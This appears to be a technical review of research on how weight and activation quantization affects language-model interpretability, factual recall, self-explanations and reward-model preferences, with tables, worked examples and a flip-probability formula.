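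Unlike the LessWrong post, their study also tested what the features can be used for. In one test, they edited features to change a single fact about a city or a Nobel laureate, such as the country, without changing others. On the residual stream, the original SAE did slightly worse than the new one for cities and better for laureates. Because rounding and pruning degrade very similar sets of features, an SAE may remain just as useful after quantization. This evidence is only indirect, because Duan's comparison used a different pruning method and removed far fewer weights.

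### Counting neurons

A neuron is a single number inside a model's MLP, so researchers can study it without training an SAE. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared fp16 models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters with 8-bit and NF4 copies, looking at the first, middle and last layers. It concluded that quantization caused no drastic change.

Rounding hardly changed the number of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every input in a dataset. It could in principle kill neurons by removing small weights, but in the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at fp16, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost no dead neurons at any precision.

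The number of salient neurons, those that contribute most to a prediction, changed more. Singh and Sajjad estimated each neuron's contribution to answers on a set of yes-or-no questions and counted the neurons with scores above 80% of the highest.

| Model | fp16 | 8-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
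| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The results suggest that quantization makes small models spread their decisions over more neurons and larger models over fewer, with Llama-2-7B as an exception. Five models are too few to establish this, and there are no repeated runs to show how much the counts vary by chance. The cut-off for counting a neuron is also fragile because it depends on the highest neuron score. If that score rises, many other neurons drop out of the count even though their contributions are unchanged.

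Redundancy, the number of neuron pairs with a correlation above 0.8, didn't change consistently either. In Phi-2 it fell from about 907,000 pairs to 749,000 at 8 bits and 782,000 at 4 bits, while in Llama-2-7B it rose from about 21,600 to 24,100 at 8 bits and 23,300 at 4 bits. In both models, 8 bits changed the count more than 4 bits did, so the size of the rounding error can't fully explain the changes. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, improved in some cases and worsened in others.

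Most of these measurements are totals, which can hide changes just as an accuracy score hides flips. Llama-2-7B had 1,280 salient neurons at fp16 and 1,279 at 8 bits, but Singh and Sajjad don't report whether they were the same neurons. "No drastic change" is also a generous summary of the models' behaviour, because although accuracy usually fell by only 1% to 4%, Phi-2 lost 17% on film reviews at 8 bits and Llama-2-7B lost 14% on detecting toxic comments at 4 bits.

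### How probes can hold while features blur

The results from Duan's frozen probes barely changed on quantized models, while the frozen-SAE test found widespread blurring. Part of the difference comes from the quantizers, since the probe study used real methods such as NF4 and GPTQ. But both results could hold even for the same quantized model.

Suppose rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both an SAE feature and a probe score. The feature is weak, with a standard deviation of 2, so its correlation with the original falls to 0.89 and it no longer counts as surviving. The probe's scores have a standard deviation of 4 within each class, and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are 12 apart, so its AUC falls only from 0.983 to 0.980. Training a probe looks for a direction that separates two classes well, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation,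 including many weak signals. AUC is also less sensitive to noise than correlation, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

SAEs also have a cut-off that linear probes lack. Gemma's SAE sets a feature to zero if its raw value is below a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and an error of −0.4 moves a raw value from 5.2 to 4.8, the feature's output drops from 5.2 to 0. The same error changes a probe's score by only 0.4. Yeung found that, with the crudest 4-bit storage, features crossing the threshold accounted for a median of 84% of the error in features that had fallen to a correlation of 0.9 or below.

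Yeung also measured features and probes on the same compressed activations from GPT-2 small. Reducing each activation from 768 numbers to 256 left only 37% of features with a correlation above 0.9, but newly trained probes lost only 0.5 percentage points of accuracy at classifying sentiment and 1.6 points at classifying news topics. Crude 4-bit storage preserved the same share of features, but the probes lost about 6 points on each task. Feature survival therefore poorly predicts how well a probe will work, and the reverse is probably also true.

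Blurring may matter most when an explanation combines many features. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studied small models that, after heavy quantization, could still write rare words but could no longer define them. It hypothesizes that each blurred feature remains usable by itself, but a precise meaning that depends on many of them is lost. If an explanation needs ten features and each is independently read correctly on a given token 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Nobody has yet tested this inside a quantized model.

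## Do patching results and explanations change?

Researchers can use activation patching to study a quantized model in two ways. They can patch within the quantized model, for example between two prompts, to find the layers, tokens and attention heads it relies on, and then check whether the original relies on the same ones. Or they can run one prompt through both models and patch an activation from the original into the quantized model, to find where a clean activation undoes the effect of rounding. An auditor who finds a circuit (a set of components that carries out a task) in a 4-bit model needs results from patching within each model, but most of the published evidence comes from patching between them. The limited direct evidence suggests that 4-bit models recall facts through the same layers and tokens as the originals.

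### Where a 4-bit model looks up facts

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They quantized each model with GPTQ and gave it sentences to complete, such as "The capital of [country] is". At fp16, Llama completed 7,777 sentences correctly. Its 4-bit copy got 2,116 of those wrong, or 27%, compared with about 12% for each of the other three models. These figures leave out any facts that only the 4-bit copy got right, so they don't measure the change in accuracy.

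To find which activations factual recall depends on, researchers set the residual stream to zero at one layer and one token and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The 4-bit and fp16 models both depended on the last token of the subject's name and on the same layers, even though the test used only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong. The effect was weaker in the 4-bit model. In the 2-bit model, the effects were scattered across locations.

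This is encouraging for an auditor, but the test is coarse. It compares averaged heat maps for one task, and a single token position is easier to preserve than a circuit of individual heads. The PAHQ circuit search on GPT-2 failed when most heads ran at 8 bits, so finer results may not carry over.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the 4-bit model's activations kept their overall structure, as measured by a similarity score called CKA. This is weaker evidence than the ablation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a setting in which CKA was still 0.916, where 1 means identical structure, even though quantization had multiplied perplexity by more than seven million.

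Another way to test localization is to recompute which neurons matter. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron in Qwen2.5-7B by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer. After quantization the scores fell, most sharply in the last two layers, and they conclude that quantization removes information stored there. But they analysed four types of fact chosen because accuracy had dropped on them. When a model becomes less confident in an answer, the neurons that promote that answer tend to score lower even if the damage is elsewhere, so the drop in the last two layers may result from damage in earlier layers.

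### Repairing a quantized model

Zhou and colleagues then ran the same prompt through the fp16 model and a quantized model, replaced the quantized model's residual stream at one layer and token with the fp16 version, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In the 4-bit model, patching the last subject token in an early layer clearly raised that probability, so the later layers can still turn a clean representation of the subject into the right answer. The same patch had no effect on the 2-bit model, so its later layers couldn't use the clean representation.

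The early layers of the 2-bit model fail too. Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first few layers of Llama to 2 bits, left the rest at fp16, and tested the model on facts that the 4-bit copy still got right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 65% with one rounded layer, 42% with two, 11% with four, and 2.5% with six.

They call the 4-bit failure signal degradation and the 2-bit failure computation collapse, and argue that the two differ in kind. In the 2-bit model, over 30% of the inputs to the MLP gates, which control how strongly each neuron fires, had the wrong sign. By a measure of overlap, only about a tenth of the most active neurons were the same as at fp16. The dividing line depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. With AWQ instead of GPTQ, the 3-bit Llama still behaved like the 4-bit one.

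If a 4-bit model fails only because a signal has weakened, a small repair should fix it. Zhou and colleagues first stored the most sensitive weights more precisely, which raised the average to 4.1–4.25 bits. Then they found the layer where the model was most confident and amplified its prediction. The table shows accuracy on the facts that each 4-bit model had lost.

| Model | 4-bit GPTQ | Sensitive weights protected | Prediction also amplified |
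|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 34% | 64% |

The repair works less well than the zeros in the table suggest. The zeros appear because the test set contains only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, and many of those were probably near-ties that any change could make correct again. On Llama's set, switching to 4-bit AWQ scored 28% without any repair. Protecting the weights did much better than that, so the conclusion about weakened signals probably holds for Llama. The amplification is harder to interpret because its strength ranged from 2 to 9 depending on the model.

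### A successful patch does not show where the error began

A patch can repair a model at a point far from the source of the error, because a clean activation carries the results of every earlier layer of the original model. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that distinguish where a patch works from where the error starts. They took four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, quantized only the weights to 3 or 4 bits, and measured how much worse each copy predicted 10,000 web documents. For patching, they used the 10% of documents with the largest errors.

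They patched several parts of the network, each across the upper half of the layers. The MLPs in these models compute two vectors from the same input, the gate and the up-projection, and multiply them before a final matrix produces the output. The table gives perplexity for 3-bit AWQ.

| Model | 16-bit | 3-bit | Attention outputs patched | MLP outputs patched | Only gates patched | Only up-projections patched |
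|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.42 | 12.26 | 11.12 | 9.73 | 10.20 | 12.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.62 | 10.68 | 9.27 | 5.95 | 6.42 | 9.97 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.60 | 8.67 | 7.61 | 6.05 | 6.13 | 12.49 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.66 | 5.25 | 4.73 | 2.73 | 2.94 | 3.24 |

Patching the gates alone closes 73% to 89% of the gap to the 16-bit model. Patching the up-projection closes 78% of the gap in Llama-3-70B, although Chang and colleagues describe it as ineffective, which is true of the three smaller models. Findings about which component matters in an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold in a much larger one.

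Most of the error in a 3-bit copy of Llama-3-8B was already in the activations when they reached the gates, so the table doesn't show that rounding the gate weights does the damage. Chang and colleagues tested this with a 3-bit version of NF4's format, which gave the model a perplexity of 11.02. Restoring all the gate weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45, while patching the gates' inputs and leaving the weights rounded lowered it to 6.53. Similarly, in Mistral-Nemo, the 3-bit copy's predictions visibly departed from the original's only from layer 33, but restoring the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered perplexity only from 8.67 to 8.05.

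A better way to find the source is to round one part of the model at a time. Zhou and colleagues did this with Llama, rounding only some of its weights to 4 bits. When they rounded the query and key weights, which determine which tokens the model attends to, it still got 90% of the previously lost facts right. It got 54% right when they rounded the attention value weights and 50% when they rounded the MLP's final matrix. In Llama, then, rounding the weights that write information did more harm than rounding those that route it. The same was true of Mistral, but in Qwen and Gemma the damage was spread more evenly.

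### Why some inputs suffer more

Chang and colleagues also found that different quantizers tend to fail on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.82, though it was 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. About two-thirds of the documents in one method's worst tenth were also in another's, compared with a tenth by chance. An auditor who gets the same result from NF4 and AWQ copies of a model therefore has weaker confirmation than two independent tests would give, because both copies may have made the same error. But quantizers don't always change behaviour in the same way. HQQ and NF4, for example, moved the panda preference in opposite directions.

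Activations in the full-precision model partly predict which documents will have large errors under 3-bit quantization. Documents with a smaller residual stream in the last layer tend to have larger errors, with correlations averaging −0.66 to −0.80 across the four models. A normalization step before each MLP explains this pattern, which is otherwise surprising because large activations should amplify errors in the weights. The step divides the residual stream by its typical size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which in late layers is often smallest for the coordinates with the largest outliers.

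For example, the residual vectors (10, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1) have lengths of about 10.1 and 2.6. Normalization divides them by 5.07 and 1.32, respectively. If the learned weight is 0.1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the others, applying the weights gives lengths of about 0.4 and 1.3. The vector without a large outlier started shorter but is now more than three times as long as the other, so the same errors in the MLP's weights can cause larger errors in its output. Chang and colleagues found this reversal in the upper layers of all four models. The evidence for the whole chain from small residuals to large errors is correlational, but a researcher can measure the residual stream at full precision to identify in advance which prompts to recheck.

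### When activations are rounded as well

The models discussed so far kept their activations at 16 bits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits, where a few outliers can cause most other values to round to zero. At the input to the MLP's final matrix, 93% to 98% of the values rounded to zero, and together these accounted for 19% to 31% of the activation's sum of squares.

Modern methods avoid most of this by rotating the activation before rounding and undoing the rotation afterwards. The rotation spreads each outlier over all the coordinates. With a full rotation, about 20% of the values rounded to zero, and those values held only 0.5% of the energy.

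Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether deleting values does more harm than ordinary noise by changing the residual stream at one layer in four ways and measuring two skills. Induction means copying the token that followed the current token when it last appeared, and retrieval means recalling the value paired with a key earlier in the prompt. The table shows the median share of the original accuracy that remained at 3 bits, across models from four families.

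| Change at one layer | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 3 bits | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 68% | 22% |
| Rounding errors with random signs | 70% | 19% |
| Rounded after rotation | 98% | 69% |

Randomizing the signs of the errors leaves their sizes unchanged, so size alone can't explain why ordinary rounding destroyed induction. Ordinary rounding does more harm because its errors are all towards zero.

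Quantizing the input to every linear layer gave a less consistent contrast between real error and noise. Without rotation, at 6 bits, matched noise caused only about half as much damage to induction as the real error. With rotation, at 4 bits, it caused 81% to 121% as much, so the real error was much more like noise. For stored facts, noise could do more damage than the real error even after rotation. Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 of 777 correct answers to rounding and 506 to Gaussian noise, at almost the same perplexity. A study of refusal needs a noise control too, but the result may hold only for the skill and quantizer tested.

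Sathyanarayanan and Xu then used patching between models to find where the retrieval damage passes. They measured how much of the lost log-probability ℓ of the correct answer each patch restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{quantized}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{quantized}}}$$

If the correct answer has a log-probability of −1 in the original model and −3 in the quantized model, a patch that brings it to −1.6 recovers 70% of the difference. The researchers ranked the attention heads on one set of prompts and restored them on another, in models with rotated 4-bit activations. They also tested the 12 highest-ranked heads for each skill one at a time.

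| Model | Attention heads | Retrieval recovered by top 30 heads (95% interval) | Heads that help alone, retrieval | Heads that help alone, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 71% (57–84%) | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 74% (61–85%) | 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 59% (50–68%) | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

For retrieval, restoring 30 heads together recovers most of the loss, but almost none of them has much effect when restored alone. In each model, none of the roughly 125 connections tested between pairs of heads helped when restored alone. A researcher who patched one head at a time would find almost nothing and might wrongly conclude that attention had little to do with the damage.

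These are probably the heads that retrieval depends on, rather than heads that quantization especially damages. Restoring the same number of heads also undid 96% of the damage from matched noise in Llama-3.2-3B and 55% in Qwen3-1.7B, but none in Qwen3-4B. Strengthening the heads that attend most to the answer raised the 4-bit Qwen3-4B's retrieval accuracy from 42% to 54%, but also raised the full-precision model's from 52% to 61%. Keeping the top heads at 8 bits recovered part of the retrieval loss and made no clear difference to accuracy on questions that test stored facts.

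Auditors more often work with copies in which only the weights are quantized. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did not run head patching on such copies, but they found that retrieval can get worse in them too. With 4-bit AWQ weights, Qwen3-8B's retrieval accuracy fell from 48% to 38%, while its perplexity rose only from 19.9 to 21.0.

### Which facts disappear

Perplexity ranks these quantizers well but understates the loss in accuracy. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of activation settings on the same model. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on trivia questions. Relative to full precision, the best settings raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and lowered trivia accuracy by 10% to 23%.

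The net change in accuracy understates how many answers changed. Of 2,000 questions, each model's best 4-bit setting lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58. Roughly 10% of answers therefore switched between correct and incorrect, about twice the net loss. The lost answers were mostly facts that few models get right. In three of the four models, quantization lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three models gave at full precision, and 6% to 9% of those that all three gave. In the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 43% and 19%.

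Chang and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that quantization harms rare material less. On questions about people and things of varying fame, their 3-bit Mistral-Nemo lost over 10 points of accuracy on moderately popular subjects and less on the most obscure ones. The two findings may be compatible, because the original model gets few obscure questions right and so has little accuracy to lose. If it gets 10% of obscure questions right and the quantized copy misses half of those, accuracy falls by 5 points. If it gets 80% of common questions right and the copy misses a tenth of those, accuracy falls by 8 points, even though each correct answer was much less likely to be lost. For an auditor who has seen the original give a particular answer, Sathyanarayanan and Xu's figures are more useful, because they count only facts that the original got right. But those figures come from activation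 quantization, so the rates for a weight-only copy may differ.

Ordinary weight-only formats cost less on average. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models 9,696 factual questions:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit bitsandbytes | 4-bit bitsandbytes | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| 14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 25.2% | 70.6% |
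| 32B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| 72B | 78.3% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% |

Accuracy hardly changes at 8 bits and usually falls by 1 to 3 points at 4 bits. The 25.2% for the 14B model with GPTQ seems more likely to come from a fault in this one test than from forgetting, because the same copy did better than the original on a reasoning task and nearly as well on questions that combine two facts. A researcher who had tested only this copy would have greatly overestimated the accuracy loss at 4 bits.

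A question that combines two facts might ask for the mother of the singer of a particular song. The model has to identify the singer, the bridge between the facts, before it can find the mother. Wang and colleagues found that quantization hurt models' ability to identify the bridge more than their ability to answer the second part, by up to 30% for the 32B model with AWQ. In the 7B and 14B models, the bridge was also harder to read from most layers at 4 bits. But most quantized copies of the 72B model answered the full question more accurately than the original. In the three smaller models, the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes copies have identical scores to two decimal places on nearly every measure. Two copies with such different rounding errors should not match that closely, so these bitsandbytes results need rechecking.

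### Do models still explain their own answers?

Users often ask a model why it gave an answer. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at full precision and with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. On average, quantization lowered the quality of the explanations by at most 4.4% and their faithfulness (how well they reflect what determined the answer) by at most 3.9%.

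They measured faithfulness in three ways. First, they planted a hint in the prompt that biases the answer and checked whether the explanation reflected it. Second, they estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compared the two. Third, they asked the model to edit a text so that its own answer would change, then gave it the edited text and checked whether it did.

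The editing test shows that such small differences are unreliable. Both papers report it for Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In the 2025 paper, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 82.0% at full precision to between 72.0% and 76.6% after quantization. In the 2026 paper, it rose slightly, from 64.8% to between 65.4% and 68.6%. The edited texts appear to be the same, since their perplexities match to two decimal places for every version of the model. The papers' results therefore probably differ because the researchers scored the answers differently, and the gap between the two full-precision results is larger than the effect of quantization in either paper.

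Wang, Feldhus and colleagues also had 48 people rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence, and report that quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%. The 2025 paper appears to describe the same user study, since the number of participants and the agreement between raters match, so the two aren't separate evidence. It gives each model's ratings on a five-point scale. Trustworthiness fell from 3.47 to about 3.0 for the 7B model's written explanations. For the 72B model's edited texts, it fell from 4.30 to 3.04 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 2.92 with 8-bit GPTQ, even though 8-bit quantization should do less damage.

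Each person rated 15 explanations, giving about 30 ratings for each combination of model, precision and explanation type. If single ratings typically vary by one point, chance alone can produce a difference of 0.5 between two averages. The drop for the 7B model is about that size, but the drop for the 72B model is too large to be explained by this variation.

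## Do quantized reward models prefer different answers?

Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually have another model, called a reward model, rate answers. Quantizing the reward model to 4 bits typically reverses its preference on 1% to 12% of pairs of answers. Most of the reversed pairs had close scores, which are more common in small models. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one study by Shewale and colleagues, which tested reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

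### Why only the sign of the margin counts

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the margin *m* between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A margin of 2 means a probability of 88%, a margin of 0 means 50%, and a margin of −2 means 12%. The standard benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), counts a pair as correct whenever the better answer has the higher score, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

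Scores can therefore change a lot without changing which answer the reward model prefers. Suppose two answers score 3.0 and 2.5. If quantization lowers both scores by 1, or halves both, the first answer still scores higher. But errors of −0.4 and +0.2 would change the scores to 2.6 and 2.7, so the second answer would score higher.

### How many preferences change

Shewale and colleagues quantized six models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from the GRM family, and compared each copy with its bf16 original on 2,985 RewardBench pairs. They used NF4, FP4, GPTQ, and plain round-to-nearest with groups of 128 weights (INT4-RTN). They tested no 8-bit copies.

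| Reward model | Churn, NF4 | Churn, FP4 | Churn, GPTQ | Churn, INT4-RTN | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.8% | 12.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% | −5.5 to −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 7.0% | −4.2 to −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 6.2% | −3.3 to −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 3.0% | −1.5 to −0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% | −0.6 to −0.4 |
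| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 2.9% | 4.6% | not tested | 5.0% | −1.5 to −0.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7% | 3.6% | not tested | 3.9% | −0.6 to −0.3 |

In Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, 60 preferences got worse and 59 got better, but such close cancellation is unusual. In 15 of the 24 Skywork comparisons, the drop in accuracy was statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests. So a benchmark score would usually show some damage, but would understate how many preferences had changed.

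Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already reported such hidden flips in compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculated how common these flips can be. If two models are each right on 60% of items, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so churn can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Developers still tend to publish aggregate results. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that a 4-bit safety classifier had better overall scores in English than the larger bf16 version. *xCOMET-lite* (2024) evaluates compressed translation-scoring models by how well their scores correlate with human ratings.

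Lower rounding error doesn't guarantee fewer flips. In the layers of Llama-3.2-1B that Shewale and colleagues checked, GPTQ's error in reproducing the original outputs was about a third of INT4-RTN's, yet GPTQ changed more preferences (9.2% compared with 7.0%).

They don't report a second bf16 run, so the noise floor is unknown. It is probably low, because a reward model scores fixed text. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested a small model that picks one of several named options. Changing the batch size in fp32 altered none of 2,294 decisions. Switching from fp32 to bf16 altered 0.9%, 8-bit rounding altered 1.5%, and 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 altered 11.0%. The 8-billion-parameter reward model's churn is just over 1%, so rounding in the bf16 reference itself could account for some of the flips.

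### A formula for flips

Let *m* be the margin at bf16 and let quantization change it to *m* + ε. Assume that the error ε follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and doesn't depend on *m*. If *m* is positive, the preference flips when ε is below −*m*. If *m* is negative, it flips when ε is above |*m*|, which is equally likely because the curve is symmetric. Both cases give

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

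where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For a margin of 0.5 and a σ of 0.4, the flip probability is Φ(−1.25), or about 11%. With the same σ, a margin of 0.1 flips 40% of the time, a margin of 0.8 about 2%, and a margin of 1.2 about 0.1%. Averaging these probabilities over all pairs predicts the churn. The researcher can measure σ directly, as the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' margins.

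The same reasoning applies to other decisions, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses it for refusals. The assumptions behind this reasoning have some independent support. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied next-token choices in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. In close calls, the gap between the top two tokens shrank about as often as it grew. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested the formula on two models that generate many tokens at once. Near-ties flipped 47% and 51% of the time. The predicted flip rates were on average within 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points of the observed rates, though σ was fitted to the flips.

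For reward models, the formula correctly predicts that pairs with smaller margins are more likely to flip, but it overestimates churn. When a pair that flips is compared with one that doesn't, the flipped pair has the smaller margin about 93% of the time. Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted churn on the other half. The prediction was too high for all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. For Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, predicted churn was 7.3% and observed churn was 3.8%. In the 16 combinations with published figures, the prediction was 1.3 to 2.5 times the observed rate.

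They do not explain this gap. The reason may be that errors are larger on pairs with large margins, where they raise σ but rarely flip the preference.

An auditor who has both versions of a reward model can predict churn more accurately by counting flips in a sample than by using the formula. On RewardBench, the churn in a sample of 200 pairs predicted churn in the rest to within 1.0 percentage point on average, while the formula was off by 2.35. The formula works better when the data changes. With σ taken from RewardBench, it predicted churn on a set of maths comparisons to within 0.6 points, whereas reusing the RewardBench churn rate gave an error of 3.4 points. A simple curve fitted to margins and flips did slightly better still, so the margins matter more than the bell-curve assumption.

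### Why small reward models are fragile

Under the formula, a margin within 2σ of zero has at least a 2.3% chance of flipping. Shewale and colleagues call this range the vulnerability window, and 89% to 100% of the flips in scalar reward models fell inside it. Under NF4, the window contained 24.9% of comparisons for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 13.3% for the 1.7-billion one and 7.0% for the 8-billion one.

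Larger models have somewhat less noise, but the main difference is their larger margins. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, σ fell by about a third, while the ratio of σ to the spread of the margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10, so the typical margin must have more than doubled. An error of 1 point matters less when a model scores good answers 9 points above bad ones than when the gap is 4 points.

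Quantization can also change more of the same model's decisions on harder data. Churn on RewardBench was in the low single digits for easy chat but reached 12% to 13% on pairs designed to mislead a judge. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on questions like those in the training data and 21.4% on public benchmarks. Small margins were much more common on the benchmarks, where 59% were below 1, compared with 4% on the familiar questions. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, found the same pattern in a search system that ranks items by distance, where 4-bit rounding reversed 2.1% of all comparisons but 10.1% of the closest fifth. Churn on an easy benchmark is therefore a poor guide to churn on an auditor's hardest cases.

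Accuracy fell in every reward-model comparison because most close calls were right to begin with, so there were more right preferences to lose. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that rounding favours wrong answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 close calls are right, and quantization flips 10% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 80 right preferences become wrong and only 40 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls even though each wrong preference was twice as likely to flip. In the published figures, wrong preferences inside the window also flipped 1.3 to 3.2 times as often as right ones, probably because their margins were smaller.

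### Judges that answer in words

Many developers use an ordinary chat model as a judge, showing it two answers and asking whether A or B is better. Shewale and colleagues took the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" as the margin. They averaged it over both orders of the answers to cancel any bias toward the first one.

| Judge | Accuracy at bf16 | Format | Churn | Churn predicted by the formula |
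|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | NF4 | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| | | INT4-RTN | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.6% | NF4 | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| | | INT4-RTN | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | NF4 | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| | | INT4-RTN | 37.6% | 23.6% |

The formula no longer reliably overestimates churn. It badly underestimates churn for Qwen2.5-3B under INT4-RTN, where preferences flipped even at margins of 3 to 5σ. A normal distribution predicts almost no flips at those margins. The model's 37.6% churn is also not far from the 50% expected if a coin toss replaced the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the risk is instead that accuracy hides churn. Its accuracy rose by 0.07 points under INT4-RTN, although 190 verdicts changed.

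Judges behind a commercial interface can give different verdicts on the same item without any known change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran four such judges at temperature zero on the same items. Verdicts varied on 0.13% of items for the steadiest judge and on 5% to 10% for the least steady, as large a share as 4-bit rounding changed in the two 7-billion-parameter judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that several providers may serve a judge under the same name, so specifying only the name doesn't guarantee the same model. Precision is one thing that could differ between providers.

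Some safety research also uses quantized judges. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* used a 4-bit model as its main judge. That judge counted fewer harmful replies than the human annotator did, though nothing shows that its precision was the reason.

### When margins shrink

Quantization can also change the size of margins systematically. Shewale and colleagues fitted the line *m*′ = *cm* + *b*, plus random error, where *m* is the margin before quantization and *m*′ is the margin after. For Qwen3-0.6B under INT4-RTN, *c* was 0.62, so a margin of 2 shrinks to about 1.2. For most other combinations of model and quantization method, *c* was between 0.8 and 1.

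Shrinking the margins never reverses a preference by itself, but it brings them closer to zero, where random errors can reverse the preference. Still, the line predicted held-out comparisons better than the one-parameter formula in only 17 of 30 cases. It did worse in five of the eight INT4-RTN cases, even though shrinkage was usually greatest there.

The size of the margin matters more when a reward model is used to train another model. Training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty equal to β times the distance from the starting model. Multiplying every margin by 0.62 is equivalent to raising β by about 60%, so the trained model would stay closer to its starting point unless the developer rescaled the rewards. Shewale and colleagues did not train a model on scores from a quantized reward model, so the practical effect is unknown.

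Benchmarks would probably miss this change. One part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) does check whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among several right ones, but the result stays the same if all the gaps shrink by the same factor.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

Developers often generate many answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*N*. Shewale and colleagues gave the bf16 and quantized versions of a reward model the same 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. A selection counts as different in the table only if neither version had a tie for first place.

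| Reward model and format | Different solution selected | Different final answer | Accuracy lost, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B, NF4 | 14.6% | 2.6% | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.7) |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, INT4-RTN | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 34.5% | 4.5% | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |
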